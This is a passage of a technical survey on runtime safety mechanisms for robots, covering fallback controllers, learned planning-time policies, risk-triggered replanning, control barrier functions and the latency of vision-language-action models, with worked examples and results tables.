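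Ten of those 22 runs came from settings where there had been no collisions before. With one controller, two opponents and a speed of 0.5 m/s, the car completed all ten runs safely on its own but collided in all ten when the fallback was added. The opponents also drove at 0.5 m/s, so a car that slowed down or stopped in front of them may have become an obstacle, although the same did not happen with three opponents. In later experiments, looking further ahead prevented all collisions, but the fallback then controlled the car much more of the time.

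Black-Box Simplex checks each fallback in its current surroundings, which is better than trusting one controller everywhere. But even this check has to assume something about other road users. A stopped car stays safe only if nobody drives into it, which is the weakness of the "passive safety" that Mitsch and colleagues describe.

### Monitors that share the sensors they judge

A monitor usually receives the same measurements as the controller it supervises. If the lidar misses an obstacle, the advanced controller plans a path through it, the monitor approves the path, and the fallback may follow a similar one. Ariane 5 also lost both its inertial units to a shared fault.

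Kochdumper and colleagues allow for sensor errors by checking every state that is consistent with a measurement. They took the limits on these errors from recorded drives of a physical model car. The car then avoided an obstacle that it had hit without the filter. The method accounts for inaccurate positions but not for obstacles that no sensor reports.

Engineers usually respond by giving the monitor its own sensors, or at least a simpler detector with known limits. The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking, which was off in Tempe, had its own radar, and the landing system in the first section uses a detector with a known range. A second detector also has to process its data while the vehicle still has room to brake, so unless it has its own processor, it uses part of the computation budget it is meant to protect.

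## Robots that learn how long to plan

In the systems described so far, engineers either fix the time a planner may take or write the rule that sets it. Magnino and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to train a policy that chooses the planning time. Their robots plan while they move, so longer planning means longer open-loop execution. In simulation, the policy brought a small ground robot to its goal far more often than any fixed planning time did. But its training only penalises collisions, and no separate check stops the robot from committing to a plan for too long.

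### One choice sets both planning time and commitment

The ground robot acts in control steps of 0.1 seconds. Its planner produces an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot commits to at once. The robot repeats three steps:

1. A finished plan takes over, and the robot measures its state.
2. The policy chooses a whole number $h$, from 1 up to a fixed maximum.
3. The robot carries out $h$ control steps of the plan open-loop. Meanwhile, the planner predicts where the robot will be at the end of them and computes the next plan from there.

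The planner simulates many random variations of a plan and averages them, giving the best ones the most weight. Both the number of variations and the distance it looks ahead are proportional to $h$, so both are five times as large at $h = 5$ as at $h = 1$. The planner ran on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor that few robots could carry.

The robot can take twice as long as one commitment to react. Suppose $h$ is always 9 and an obstacle changes direction just after a measurement. The robot detects the change at its next measurement, 0.9 seconds later, then follows its existing plan for another 0.9 seconds while the planner takes the change into account, so it responds after 1.8 seconds. A policy that drops to $h = 1$ as soon as it detects the change responds after 1 second. Adapting the budget can therefore shorten the delay after detection but not the delay before it, because the robot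 committed to the first 0.9 seconds before the obstacle changed direction.

### The semi-Markov formulation

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Every action takes one time step. In a semi-Markov decision process, actions can last for different lengths of time. Here the action is the choice of $h$, and its value in state $s$ is

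$$Q(s,h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\gamma^j\rho_j + \gamma^h V(s')\right].$$

The sum adds the rewards $\rho_j$ that the robot collects during the commitment. $V(s')$ is the value of the state in which it makes its next choice. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The exponent in $\gamma^h$ makes ten steps count as the same length of time whether the robot takes them in one commitment or in ten.

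Adding up rewards by chunk gives the same total as adding them up by step, so a policy that chooses $h$ optimally also performs the original task as well as this planner allows. The value of planning for $h$ steps instead of one is $Q(s,h) - Q(s,1)$. Unlike the value-of-computation formula in the first section, this difference has no separate penalty for time. If the robot is far from any obstacle, a longer commitment does almost no harm, and the better plan raises the value. If another robot is about to cross its path, a longer commitment makes a collision more likely, which lowers the value.

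### What the policy observes

The policy is a small neural network. It receives the robot's state, the previous value of $h$, the plan the robot is about to follow, and three statistics from the planner's latest search.

One statistic is the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the planner spread its weight over the $K$ variations it tried. It equals $1/(K\sum_i w_i^2)$, where $w_i$ is variation $i$'s share of the weight. With 100 variations, it is 1 if they all have equal weight and 0.01 if one has all the weight. A low value means that a few variations determine the plan. A high value can mean either that the search has settled on a solution or that no variation is much better than the others.

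The planner also reports the earliest step at which any simulated variation breaks a limit, such as by touching an obstacle, and how far nearby objects have ended up from their predicted positions. The policy can then learn to commit for less time when recent predictions have been poor. These statistics need no additional search.

In the navigation tests, the policy succeeded in 98% of runs with all its inputs, 86% without the planner's statistics, and 74% with only those statistics.

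The time until a variation breaks a limit resembles a safe upper bound on $h$, since committing for longer might take the robot into an obstacle. But the policy receives this time only as an input and may still choose a longer commitment.

### The price of a collision

In the navigation task, the reward at each step is

$$\rho = -\lVert p - p_g\rVert^2 - 3000\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{collision}},$$

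where $p$ is the robot's position and $p_g$ the goal. The robot loses points every step until it arrives, and loses 3,000 if it collides. Either event ends the run.

Collisions are penalized rather than limited by a constraint, so the policy can trade safety for speed. A robot that waits 3 m from its goal loses 9 points per step, or 90 per second. Ignoring discounting, saving one second is therefore worth an increase in collision risk of up to $90/3000$, or 3 percentage points. The reward actually favors slightly more risk than this, because a collision also ends the run and prevents further losses.

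### Navigation against fixed budgets

Magnino and colleagues ran 100 simulated episodes in each of three scenarios. In "barrier", the robot has to get round a fixed wall while avoiding three randomly moving obstacles. In "merging lane", another robot crosses its path, again with three randomly moving obstacles nearby. In "highway", five obstacles move from side to side.

| Success rate (%) | Learned budget | $h=1$ | $h=5$ | $h=9$ |
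|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 97 | 12 | 73 | 63 |
| Merging lane | 100 | 100 | 63 | 61 |
| Highway | 99 | 78 | 92 | 8 |

These results are strong evidence against using a single fixed budget. With $h = 1$, the robot never failed in the merging lane but rarely got past the wall, which requires a longer search. With $h = 9$, it got past the wall much more often but failed in most highway runs. In the merging lane, the learned policy started with a large budget to find a route, then reduced it to $h = 1$ while passing the crossing robot and again in a narrow gap between fixed obstacles. It succeeded no more often there than the fixed budget of $h = 1$, but it drove more smoothly.

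Averaged over all three scenarios, the learned policy succeeded in 99% of runs and the best fixed budget, $h = 5$, in 76%. Part of this gain comes from recognising the scenario. Choosing the best of the three tabulated budgets for each scenario in advance would achieve 88%, so changing the budget within a scenario adds at most about ten percentage points.

A failed run is not necessarily a collision, and the difference matters because hitting a person is a safety problem, while getting stuck behind a wall is a performance problem. In the barrier scenario, the robot with $h = 1$ failed in 88 of 100 runs, but its average return (its total reward for a run) was −1,523. Each collision subtracts 3,000 from the return, so at most 50 runs can have ended in one. The robot must have failed in some other way in at least 38 runs, probably by never getting round the wall. The learned policy failed in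 only four of 300 runs, but the paper does not report how many of those failures were collisions.

The researchers also ran the policy on a physical robot in the merging lane without retraining it. The policy behaved much as it had in simulation, but they give no success rate for these runs.

### A suspended load and a pushing task

In a second simulated task, a drone carried a load on a cable to two targets in turn and had to hold it steady at each. The swinging load quickly made plans out of date, so the control steps lasted only 0.02 seconds. The policy succeeded in 80% of trials, while every fixed budget failed. The policy used long commitments during steady flight, when a longer search produces a better plan, and short ones near the targets.

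A hand-written rule might reproduce this simple pattern, for example by shortening the commitment within a set distance of each target. The experiments compare the policy only with fixed budgets and with versions of the policy that lack some inputs, so they do not show how much of the benefit requires learning.

The drone's reward also shows how hard it is to set the penalty for an accident. A collision of the drone or the end of the cable subtracts 300 points, while settling at the first target adds 250, plus up to 100 for precision. A flight that settles perfectly and then has one such collision can still have a positive total from these two terms.

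In the third task, a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block onto a target. The policy chose $h = 8$ at every decision and matched the best fixed budget for position, with an average error of 0.65 cm, compared with 9.41 cm for $h = 1$. Magnino and colleagues explain that the planner had an exact model and nothing disturbed the block, so frequent feedback was of little benefit. Lin and colleagues call the potential benefit of metareasoning in a task the "metareasoning gap", and here it was apparently close to zero.

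Reassuringly, the policy did not vary its budget when there was no reason to. But it learned to ignore new measurements for 0.32 seconds at a time because nothing unexpected happened in training. If the same policy controlled a real arm beside a person, its training would not have taught it to react faster when the person reached for the block.

### How far the return can drift from the prediction

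The planner's model is never exact, and while the robot runs open-loop, its real state drifts away from the predicted one. Magnino and colleagues prove a limit on how much this drift can change the rewards. Let $e_0$ be the expected error in the predicted state when a chunk begins, and let $\delta$ be the most that the model's inaccuracy can add in one step. The proof also needs two Lipschitz constants, which limit how sharply a function can change. $L_P$ is the largest factor by which the dynamics can multiply an existing error in one step, and $L_\rho$ is the most the reward can change per unit of error in the state. The expected error after $j$ steps is then at most

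$$e_j = L_P\,e_{j-1} + \delta,$$

and the expected difference between the predicted and actual rewards, added up over a commitment of $h$ steps, is at most

$$B(h) = L_\rho\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\gamma^j e_j.$$

For any tolerance $\epsilon$ of at least $L_\rho e_0$, there is a longest commitment up to which $B(h)$ stays within $\epsilon$, though it may be infinite. Suppose that $L_\rho = 1$, $L_P = 1.1$, $\delta = 0.02$, $e_0 = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$:

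| Commitment $h$ | State error at its last step | Discounted error | Total $B(h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.077 | 0.171 |

The longest allowed commitment is three steps. Halving the model error to 0.01 would not extend it, because four steps would still give a total of 0.108.

The robot also can't repeat a three-step commitment indefinitely under this limit. The planner computes the next plan while the robot carries out those three steps, so it has to predict where the robot will end up. Even if the robot measures its state exactly at the start, the prediction can be off by $0.02 \times (1 + 1.1 + 1.21) = 0.066$. Starting with that error, the robot can commit to only one step next under the same tolerance. Magnino and colleagues note that the maximum $h$ should allow for this inherited error,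 but they do not calculate a maximum for any of their robots.

The theorem limits the change in return, not the chance of a collision. It requires a reward that changes gradually with the state, but the navigation reward drops by 3,000 when the robot touches an obstacle, so no finite $L_\rho$ exists. Smoothing the drop does not help much. If the penalty builds up over the last centimetre before contact, $L_\rho$ is about 300,000 per metre. With an initial error of 1 cm, the smallest tolerance for which the theorem holds is 3,000, which equals the full collision penalty.

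The limit also applies to an average, so a robot can meet it despite rare large errors if most of its errors are small. It compares the robot's real path with its predicted one. The predicted path may itself be unsafe, and a robot that follows it exactly has no deviation.

### Earlier and parallel work

Learned planning budgets developed from research on when to stop an anytime planner. In *Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning*, Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues train a neural network to decide at each moment whether to stop and, if not, how to adjust the planner's settings. One of their planners, weighted A*, has a setting that controls how strongly it favours routes that seem close to the goal. The planner finds a usable route sooner when this setting is high, but lowering it can lead to a better route later. The network's reward is the improvement in the plan minus a time penalty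 that the designer chooses. With the 2024 method of Budd and colleagues, the robot also decides how long to plan before it starts to act.

Lin and colleagues let an agent alternate between planning and acting. Their opening example is a Mars rover that must decide what to do as a sandstorm approaches. Their method needs no training, but it considers only the immediate benefit of one more planning step, so it cannot postpone planning until a better moment.

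Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, train a policy to decide when to plan and for how long. In one simulation, a robot crosses a radioactive area and receives radiation while it stops to plan. In one run, the policy planned briefly at the start, moved to a spot with low radiation, planned there for longer, then paused only once more on the 80-step route to the goal. Across 1,000 test problems, Lin and colleagues' method incurred 2.4 times as much excess cost as the learned policy (excess cost is the cost above that of an optimal route when planning adds no cost). In another simulation, where a shortcut might be blocked, the best fixed ratio of planning to acting incurred 51% more excess cost than the learned policy.

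An average cost is a reasonable measure of radiation dose, which builds up gradually, but a less reasonable measure of collisions. Budd and colleagues also assume that the planner has a perfect model and that the training problems are representative of those the robot will meet.

*Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studies video games that keep running while the agent plans. It also uses a semi-Markov formulation, in which the agent chooses to plan for one to four frames. Unlike Magnino and colleagues' robots, this agent reacts while it plans. A fast "reflex" policy uses each new frame to choose an action in about two milliseconds, while a slower search explores possible continuations in the background. Magnino and colleagues present not needing a reflex policy as an advantage of their method. This makes the method simpler to build, but the robot cannot respond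 to a new obstacle during a commitment.

The learned budget outscored the best fixed one by 10% in Pac-Man, 65% in a real-time version of Tetris and 11% in Snake. According to one summary in the paper, the policy plans deeply when the state is dangerous or constrained. This fits Tetris, where it searched longer on crowded boards, and Snake, where it searched longer when it had few safe moves. In Pac-Man it did the opposite, reacting immediately when a ghost was close and planning longer when the ghosts were far away. The difference probably depends on how fast the danger grows during planning. A crowded board requires a careful choice, but a nearby ghost can catch the player before the search ends.

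Muppidi and colleagues then ran the games and the planner on separate processors, without retraining the policy. Scores stayed close to those in simulation. The fastest processor comfortably met its deadlines, but the slowest missed many at the highest frame rates. A learned budget depends on the hardware, because a policy that has learned what four frames of search can achieve may choose badly if the same search takes five on a slower processor.

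### Why the policy should not be the only protection

A fixed budget does not guarantee safety either, and in the navigation tests it failed much more often than the learned policy. The learned policy is clearly better than a fixed $h = 5$ with no other safeguard. It can also reduce how often a separate safety mechanism intervenes, because it tends to shorten commitments near obstacles.

But the policy learns how cautious to be during training. If every obstacle in the simulator moves slower than 1 m/s, the policy may learn that nine open-loop steps are harmless at a distance of 2 m, and may make the same choice when a cyclist approaches at 5 m/s. The planner's statistics help somewhat, but the mismatch between predicted and actual positions appears only after a prediction has failed. By then the robot may already have used most of its braking distance on one sequence of open-loop steps.

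Svegliato, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, handle safety separately from the robot's task. One process carries out the task while several safety processes run in parallel, each responsible for one kind of danger. A safety process can override part of the task process's behavior, and a conflict resolver chooses an action when the safety processes disagree. The goal is to keep dangers from becoming severe while interfering with the task as little as possible. The researchers tested the system on a simulated planetary rover.

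*Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, describes an earlier system that alternates between a main decision process and handlers for unexpected situations. In both systems, metareasoning means supervising the robot's decisions rather than deciding how long it should plan.

In Magnino and colleagues' reward, faster progress can compensate for a higher risk of collision. A separate safety process can assess the danger regardless of progress on the task. If it kept reading the sensors during an action chunk, it could also interrupt the chunk, which the budget policy cannot do. Adding such a process does not prove that the robot is safe, because the process covers only the dangers its designers anticipated and depends on its own models of them.

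### Adding a hard limit on commitment

A stronger design would calculate a safe maximum for $h$ at each decision and let the policy choose any value up to it. The cruise-control monitor and the satellite's event trigger limit their learned policies in this way. For cars, the method of Magdici, Ye and Althoff finds the last moment at which an emergency manoeuvre would still work. Magnino and colleagues cite this method but distinguish it from their own because it is meant to save computation and ignores how more time can improve a plan. The two methods could still be combined, with the first setting the maximum and the second choosing the best value up to it.

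Suppose a robot moves at a constant 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², and an obstacle may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. By the stopping formula in the first section, the robot needs 0.5 m for braking, including the distance the obstacle covers in that time, plus 1.5 m for every second before it brakes. If the obstacle is 1.5 m away, the robot has 0.67 seconds before it must brake, or six full control steps. It needs one of these to compute the braking command after the next measurement, so the maximum is $h = 5$. At 0.9 m the maximum is $h = 1$, and at 0.7 m the robot has to brake immediately.

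The calculation needs worst-case limits on braking, disturbances and the speed of obstacles, including obstacles the robot has not yet detected. The average model error in the theorem is not enough. The robot also needs a fallback that works without the planner, in case a plan arrives late or no value of $h$ is safe. The calculation has to finish on time, and the distance the robot travels during it has to be subtracted from the same available distance.

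The limit is easy to enforce because the policy assigns a probability to each value of $h$, and the software can exclude values above the maximum. Engineers should also apply the limit during training. Otherwise the policy may learn to rely on long commitments that it cannot make once deployed.

However, the limit could prevent the robot from finding a way past an obstacle, because it allows only the shortest commitments near obstacles, and in this design a short commitment also means a short search. In the barrier scenario, a robot that always used $h = 1$ succeeded in only 12% of runs. To avoid this, a reflex controller could act at every step while a longer search continues in the background, as in Muppidi and colleagues' games. The reflex controller would then need its own safety check, or the robot could instead follow a stored sequence that has already passed one, as in Black-Box Simplex.

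## Searching for a safer plan only when an alarm sounds

Magnino and colleagues' policy decides how long each search for a plan lasts. A robot that can produce a plan quickly may save more computation by searching only when the quick plan looks dangerous. In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for simulated robots that see only through a camera. They prove that it acts exactly like a system that searches at every decision. But both systems rely on the same learned alarm, so the proof does not show that either is safe.

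### From a camera image to an alarm

The quick plans come from the controller described in *INTACT* (Sun, Zhao and Zhang, 2026). A neural network takes the current camera image and an image of the goal, and outputs a sequence of actions. This takes about 1/300 as long as a standard search, which simulates many candidate plans and keeps the best. The controller's plans are meant only to reach the goal, so they may move a robot arm through a forbidden zone.

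Deng and colleagues leave this controller unchanged and add a check. The controller comes with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop if the robot takes certain actions. A small extra network, the risk head, uses these predictions to give each block of five actions a risk score. If any score is above a threshold, the alarm sounds. The researchers trained the risk head on simulated plans, for which the simulator could detect which actions broke a safety rule.

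The risk head needs the world model's predictions. In one test, it had to rank a hazardous plan above a safe one when both started from the same image. With only the current image's features, it was right 50% of the time, which is chance. Adding the planned actions raised this to 55% on one task and 53% on the other. With the predicted consequences, it was right 79% of the time on both.

### What the search does

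After an alarm, the search tries 128 random variations of the plan, picks the best eight and centres the next round on them. After three rounds it has scored 385 candidates. It rejects every candidate that would raise the alarm, then chooses the remaining one closest to the original plan. If none remains, the robot either stays still or takes the candidate with the lowest risk, depending on the configuration.

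The search's choice depends on how "closest" is defined. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a wall at speed 1. If the distance between two actions is the squared difference between their velocities, stopping has a distance of 1 and moving sideways at half speed has a distance of 1.25. The search would choose to stop, and the robot could get stuck. Deng and colleagues add a penalty for changing speed, which raises the distances to 2 and 1.5, so the robot moves sideways. On a maze task, this reduced unnecessary stops from 2.1 to 0.7 per run. The share of runs that reached the goal safely rose from 72.14% to 75.78%, but the share with a safety violation also rose, from 7.55% to 9.11%.

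### Why skipping the search changes nothing

If the original plan raises no alarm, searching anyway doesn't change what the robot does. The original plan is one of the candidates, and it passes because the search applies the same test as the alarm. The search then returns the passing candidate closest to the original plan. That is the original plan itself, since its distance is zero and every other candidate's is greater.

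If the alarm does sound, both systems run the same search with the same random numbers and find the same plan. They therefore take the same action from the same state and reach the same next state. Repeating this argument for each decision shows that the entire runs are identical. The proof would fail if the search picked the candidate with the lowest risk, because the search would then sometimes replace a plan that had passed.

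Deng and colleagues confirmed the result in simulation, where every action matched in 1,968 pairs of runs across five tasks. The reduction in computing time from skipping unnecessary searches ranged from 17.71% on the maze task to 70.41% on a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block.

These savings are averages, and the slowest decisions can take longer. On the maze task, one in 20 of the triggered system's decisions took more than 196 milliseconds, compared with 172 milliseconds for the system that always searched. This is probably because the triggered system must finish its alarm check before starting the search. As with the cruise-control monitor, the longest delays occur when a quick decision matters most.

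### When the alarm misses a hazard

The proof holds no matter how poor the risk head is. If the risk head passes a hazardous plan, the triggered system executes it. The full search returns the same plan, because the plan has passed the test and its distance is zero. A risk head that never raised an alarm would therefore satisfy the theorem and save the most time.

The safety evidence comes from separate experiments that compare the original controller with the version that has an alarm. The safe arrival rate is the share of runs that reach the goal without breaking a safety rule.

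| Task | Violations, original (%) | Violations, with alarm (%) | Safe arrivals, original (%) | Safe arrivals, with alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (moving between rooms) | 21.50 | 2.33 | 75.50 | 88.17 |
| Reacher (moving an arm) | 84.50 | 37.83 | 8.50 | 50.17 |
| PointMaze (crossing a maze) | 50.00 | 8.59 | 50.00 | 77.34 |
| Cube (moving a block) | 2.31 | 1.14 | 97.49 | 97.89 |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 16.51 | 15.43 | 75.62 | 75.66 |

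On the first two navigation tasks and the arm task, counting only arrivals would hide many violations. In one TwoRoom test, the original controller reached the goal in 203 of 300 runs but broke a safety rule in 89 of those 203. The simulator lets a robot slide along a wall after driving into it, so a robot that collides can still reach the goal.

The alarm clearly helps on the first three tasks, but more than a third of Reacher runs still include a violation. Some of the remaining violations probably occur because the risk heads miss hazards. In tests on candidate plans, they missed 68 of 795 hazardous plans on TwoRoom, 17 of 330 on Reacher, 242 of 6,013 on PointMaze and 21 of 99 on Cube.

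Because of these misses, the search can choose a hazardous candidate more often than the miss rate alone would indicate. Suppose that 300 of the 385 candidates are hazardous and the risk head misses 5% of them. Then 15 hazardous candidates pass along with the 85 safe ones, and a random choice among these 100 would be hazardous 15% of the time. The search instead picks the candidate closest to a plan that looked dangerous, and hazardous candidates are likely to be among the closest.

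Deng and colleagues also tested a method that responds to an alarm by choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted risk. On Reacher, this method had violations in 22.00% of runs, compared with 37.83% for their own, but it reached the goal less often, so the two methods' safe arrival rates were almost equal. The comparison is not exact because the methods replanned at different intervals.

A risk head can rank plans well and still work poorly as an alarm. On PushT, one version ranked a hazardous plan above a safe one 98.5% of the time. With a threshold that gave no false alarms on 242 safe plans, it flagged only 3.51% of hazardous candidates. A lower threshold flagged 96.49% but gave 17 false alarms. The search then often found no acceptable plan, and the safe arrival rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. Such errors can be acceptable in Perseverance's learned ranking because ACE still checks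 the chosen path, but here the learned score is the last check.

Some false alarms come from looking too far ahead. In one Cube run, the original plan would have reached the goal safely in four steps. The alarm rejected it because of predicted violations in later steps, which the robot would never have carried out.

### When the searches run out

In another experiment, the robot could search at no more than half of its decisions. Deng and colleagues compared searching when the alarm sounded with searching at regular intervals or at random. Each cell gives the safe arrival rate, then the violation rate, in per cent.

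| When the robot searches | TwoRoom | Reacher | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| At alarms | 83.17 / 11.33 | 49.00 / 39.33 | 83.85 / 15.89 |
| At regular intervals | 83.17 / 12.33 | 32.00 / 56.50 | 77.86 / 21.35 |
| At random | 77.33 / 18.17 | 25.00 / 65.83 | 72.66 / 26.30 |

The alarm is a good guide to where a limited number of searches will help. On Reacher, searching only when the alarm sounded raised the safe arrival rate by 17 percentage points over regular searches, with almost the same computing time. On TwoRoom, it was about as safe as regular searches but took 27% less time.

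Once the robot has used up its searches, however, an alarm has no effect. In the main experiments, the robot could search at most four times per run on TwoRoom and Reacher, and then followed the original controller to the end, so it could carry out a plan that its risk head would reject. A TwoRoom run lasts at most 50 steps with a decision every 15, so it has at most four decisions and the cap makes no difference. A Reacher run can have 14 decisions, so the robot could be unprotected for most of it.

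The cap probably explains only part of Reacher's high violation rate. In a test that allowed a search at every alarm, with a decision every 25 steps instead of 15, the rate was still 31.83%.

Deng and colleagues capped the searches because a moderate cap can raise the safe arrival rate. On PointMaze, allowing searches at only half of the decisions raised it from 75.78% to 83.85%, but violations also rose, from 9.11% to 15.89%. In the remaining runs, the robot stayed safe but did not arrive in time. Per 1,000 runs, the cap turned about 149 of these harmless failures into 81 safe arrivals and 68 violations. The safe arrival rate improved despite the added violations because stopping and hitting a wall are equal failures under this measure. Near people, it would be better for the robot to stop the first time an alarm sounds and it has no searches left.

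With a cap on searches, searching only after an alarm is also no longer equivalent to searching at every decision. A system that searched at every decision would use its four searches on the first four decisions, whether or not they were dangerous.

### Control barrier functions

If engineers know how a system responds to commands, they can calculate a safety limit instead of learning one. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a common method. It uses a function $h$ of the system's state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. A command $u$ is acceptable if

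$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The system may approach the boundary quickly from far away, but must slow down as it gets closer and may not cross it.

If a robot can set its speed $v$ directly and is a distance $d$ from a wall, choosing $h=d$ and $\alpha(h)=h$ gives the limit $v \le d$. The robot may then drive at 2 m/s from 2 m away but at only 0.5 m/s from half a metre. A safety filter reduces any higher proposed speed to this limit. Ames and colleagues give the theorem that a sufficiently smooth controller keeps the system in its safe set if it always meets the barrier condition. A robot that can't change its speed instantly needs a different $h$ that also accounts for its stopping distance.

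The theorem assumes that the command changes continuously with the state. With $\alpha(h)=4h$, the robot in the example is allowed to drive at 2 m/s when it is 0.5 m from the wall. If it holds that command for 0.3 seconds while it computes the next one, it hits the wall, because it would travel 0.6 m in that time.

### Skipping a computation that is itself a safety filter

*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalence like Deng and colleagues', but for a barrier filter. A filter with several safety limits normally has to solve an optimisation problem to find the acceptable command closest to the proposed one. The paper's version stores which limits restricted the last command. As long as the same limits restrict the new one, a formula gives the exact solution, and a short test shows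 whether they do. If the test fails, the system runs the full computation.

In a simulated aircraft, the full computation ran only eight times in 3,000 steps. Because the full computation is a safety filter, matching its output preserves whatever protection the filter provides. In this example, the filter could exceed a limit at a penalty when no command satisfied every limit, so its protection was not absolute.

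### An alarm that leaves time to compute

Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, use known dynamics to decide when a safety computation has to start. A spacecraft keeps using its old command until the new one is ready, which takes up to $T$ seconds. Let $r$ be the amount by which the old command falls short of the barrier condition, so that a negative value is a safety margin. If $r$ can rise by at most $a$ per second, the computation must start while

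$$r \le -aT.$$

In the simulation, $a$ is about 0.134 and $T$ is 0.05 seconds, so the alarm has to sound before the margin shrinks to 0.0067. The new command also needs its own margin, because the spacecraft moves while the computer calculates the command.

Over 120 seconds, this system ran 142 safety computations, compared with 2,401 for a filter that ran every 0.05 seconds with the same allowance for delay. Both met the barrier condition throughout. Only four of the 142 computations were necessary for safety, and the rest kept the spacecraft close to its intended control. A regular filter without the allowance briefly broke the barrier condition, although the spacecraft stayed in its safe set.

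The guarantee requires the exact state, linear dynamics, bounded disturbances, enough thrust and a known limit on computing time. That limit must be short, at most about 0.057 seconds with the paper's settings. Engineers can partly relax the need for a known model. *Event-Triggered Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2021) uses a simple model that adapts to the real system, and adds a condition that guarantees safety between updates.

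### ASAP: safe plans in any number of steps

*ASAP* (Huang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applies the barrier idea to generative planners, which learn from recorded examples and turn random numbers into a plan. Most of these planners do this in many small steps. Earlier methods that guarantee safety correct the plan repeatedly along the way, which can take more than half a minute. *ASAP* uses a model that can take steps of any size, so it can produce a plan in one step or several.

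ASAP's barrier function is the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside the obstacle. After each step, ASAP moves each planned position by the smallest amount that brings this distance to a required value. The required value starts below zero and rises to zero at the last step. At that step, a position still 0.2 m inside an obstacle moves 0.2 m straight out to the edge. The correction is exact however large the step was, because the signed distance along that line changes by exactly the distance moved. Using fewer steps can make the plan worse, but the final positions still have to be outside the obstacles.

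In simulation, ASAP planned a route through a maze in 0.06 seconds, while earlier planners with a safety guarantee took at least 15.5 seconds. For a hopping robot it took 0.05 seconds instead of at least 1.03, and for an arm stacking blocks 0.10 seconds instead of at least 37. It had no violations in the 10 or 20 trials of each task, and its task scores were similar to those of the other planners with a guarantee. CoBL, which has no guarantee, also had no violations in the maze and took 2.26 seconds, but its task score there was about half of ASAP's, and it had violations on the other two tasks.

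The researchers also tested ASAP on a real robot arm that handed over an ice cream while avoiding a juicer that was not in its training examples. In 20 trials, ASAP took 0.04 seconds per plan and had no violations. The reported speed-up of more than 200 times is relative to a planner that took 13.23 seconds. Another planner without violations achieved the same task score in 2.28 seconds, about 57 times as long as ASAP took. The researchers entered the positions of the ice cream and the hand themselves, so the trials tested planning but not perception. They also removed the real juicer for runs in which the arm might have hit it.

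ASAP does not need a model of how the robot moves, but its proof requires the exact signed distance to the obstacles. A version with an added margin tolerates errors in this distance up to a known bound. The proof also covers only the planned positions, not the movement between them. Suppose a plan passes straight through the centre of a pillar of radius 0.5 m, with one position 0.1 m before the centre and the next 0.1 m after it. ASAP would move the first position back to the near edge and the second forward to the far edge. Both positions are safe, but the direct path between them still goes through the pillar. Huang, Yue and colleagues leave to future work "dynamic consistency", which concerns whether the robot can follow the plan.

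### What each kind of gate can promise

Deng and colleagues' alarm guarantees that skipping a search will not change the robot's actions if searches are not capped. The rate at which it catches hazards was measured in testing and holds only for plans like those tested. In one test on Reacher, it caught all 18 hazardous plans that the original controller proposed, but that result is also consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 15%.

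A barrier condition covers every state that fits its assumptions, including untested ones. Engineers must show that the assumptions hold, which is easier when they concern quantities such as braking force, computing time or the error of a distance sensor. A robot with only camera images and a learned world model may not have reliable values for these quantities.

Giving a learned alarm more information about distances can still help. In a PointMaze test, violations fell from 46.88% to 3.12% when the risk head received a local map of risk around the robot's predicted positions instead of general image features. But a network produced that map from the camera image, so the result carries no guarantee. If the robot has a distance sensor with a known error, a barrier filter could check every command while the learned alarm decides when to search for a better plan. The filter would keep working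 after the robot had used up its searches.

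## Robots run by large vision-language models: monitors that cost reaction time

The robots in the last section receive their goal as an image. Many newer robots follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "place the blue ball into the open drawer", and run on models with billions of parameters. Such a model can take longer to produce one answer than the motors can go without a new command. A monitor that uses a similar model to look for danger can take several seconds.

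### From an image and an instruction to motion

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A visual encoder converts patches of each image into lists of numbers. A language model combines these with the instruction and, in many systems, with the positions of the robot's joints. An action decoder turns the result into motor commands.

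Developers usually start from components pretrained on internet images and text, then train the model to imitate recorded demonstrations. The training objective rewards the model only for matching the demonstrator's actions and has no separate term for collisions, so the model learns only as much caution as the demonstrations contain.

The decoder affects how long the model takes to produce a command. Some decoders produce the numbers in a command one after another, so commands take longer for robots with more joints. Others output the whole command at once. Flow-matching decoders start from random numbers and refine them into a movement in a few steps.

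Even when the decoder is fast, the rest of the network adds delay. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of π0, a VLA model with 3 billion parameters that is meant to supply a command every 20 milliseconds. On a powerful desktop graphics card, it spends 46 milliseconds processing its input before it begins to compute a movement. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, takes at least 321 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, even in a version that other researchers optimised for speed. If the computer is not on the robot, the connection between them adds to the delay.

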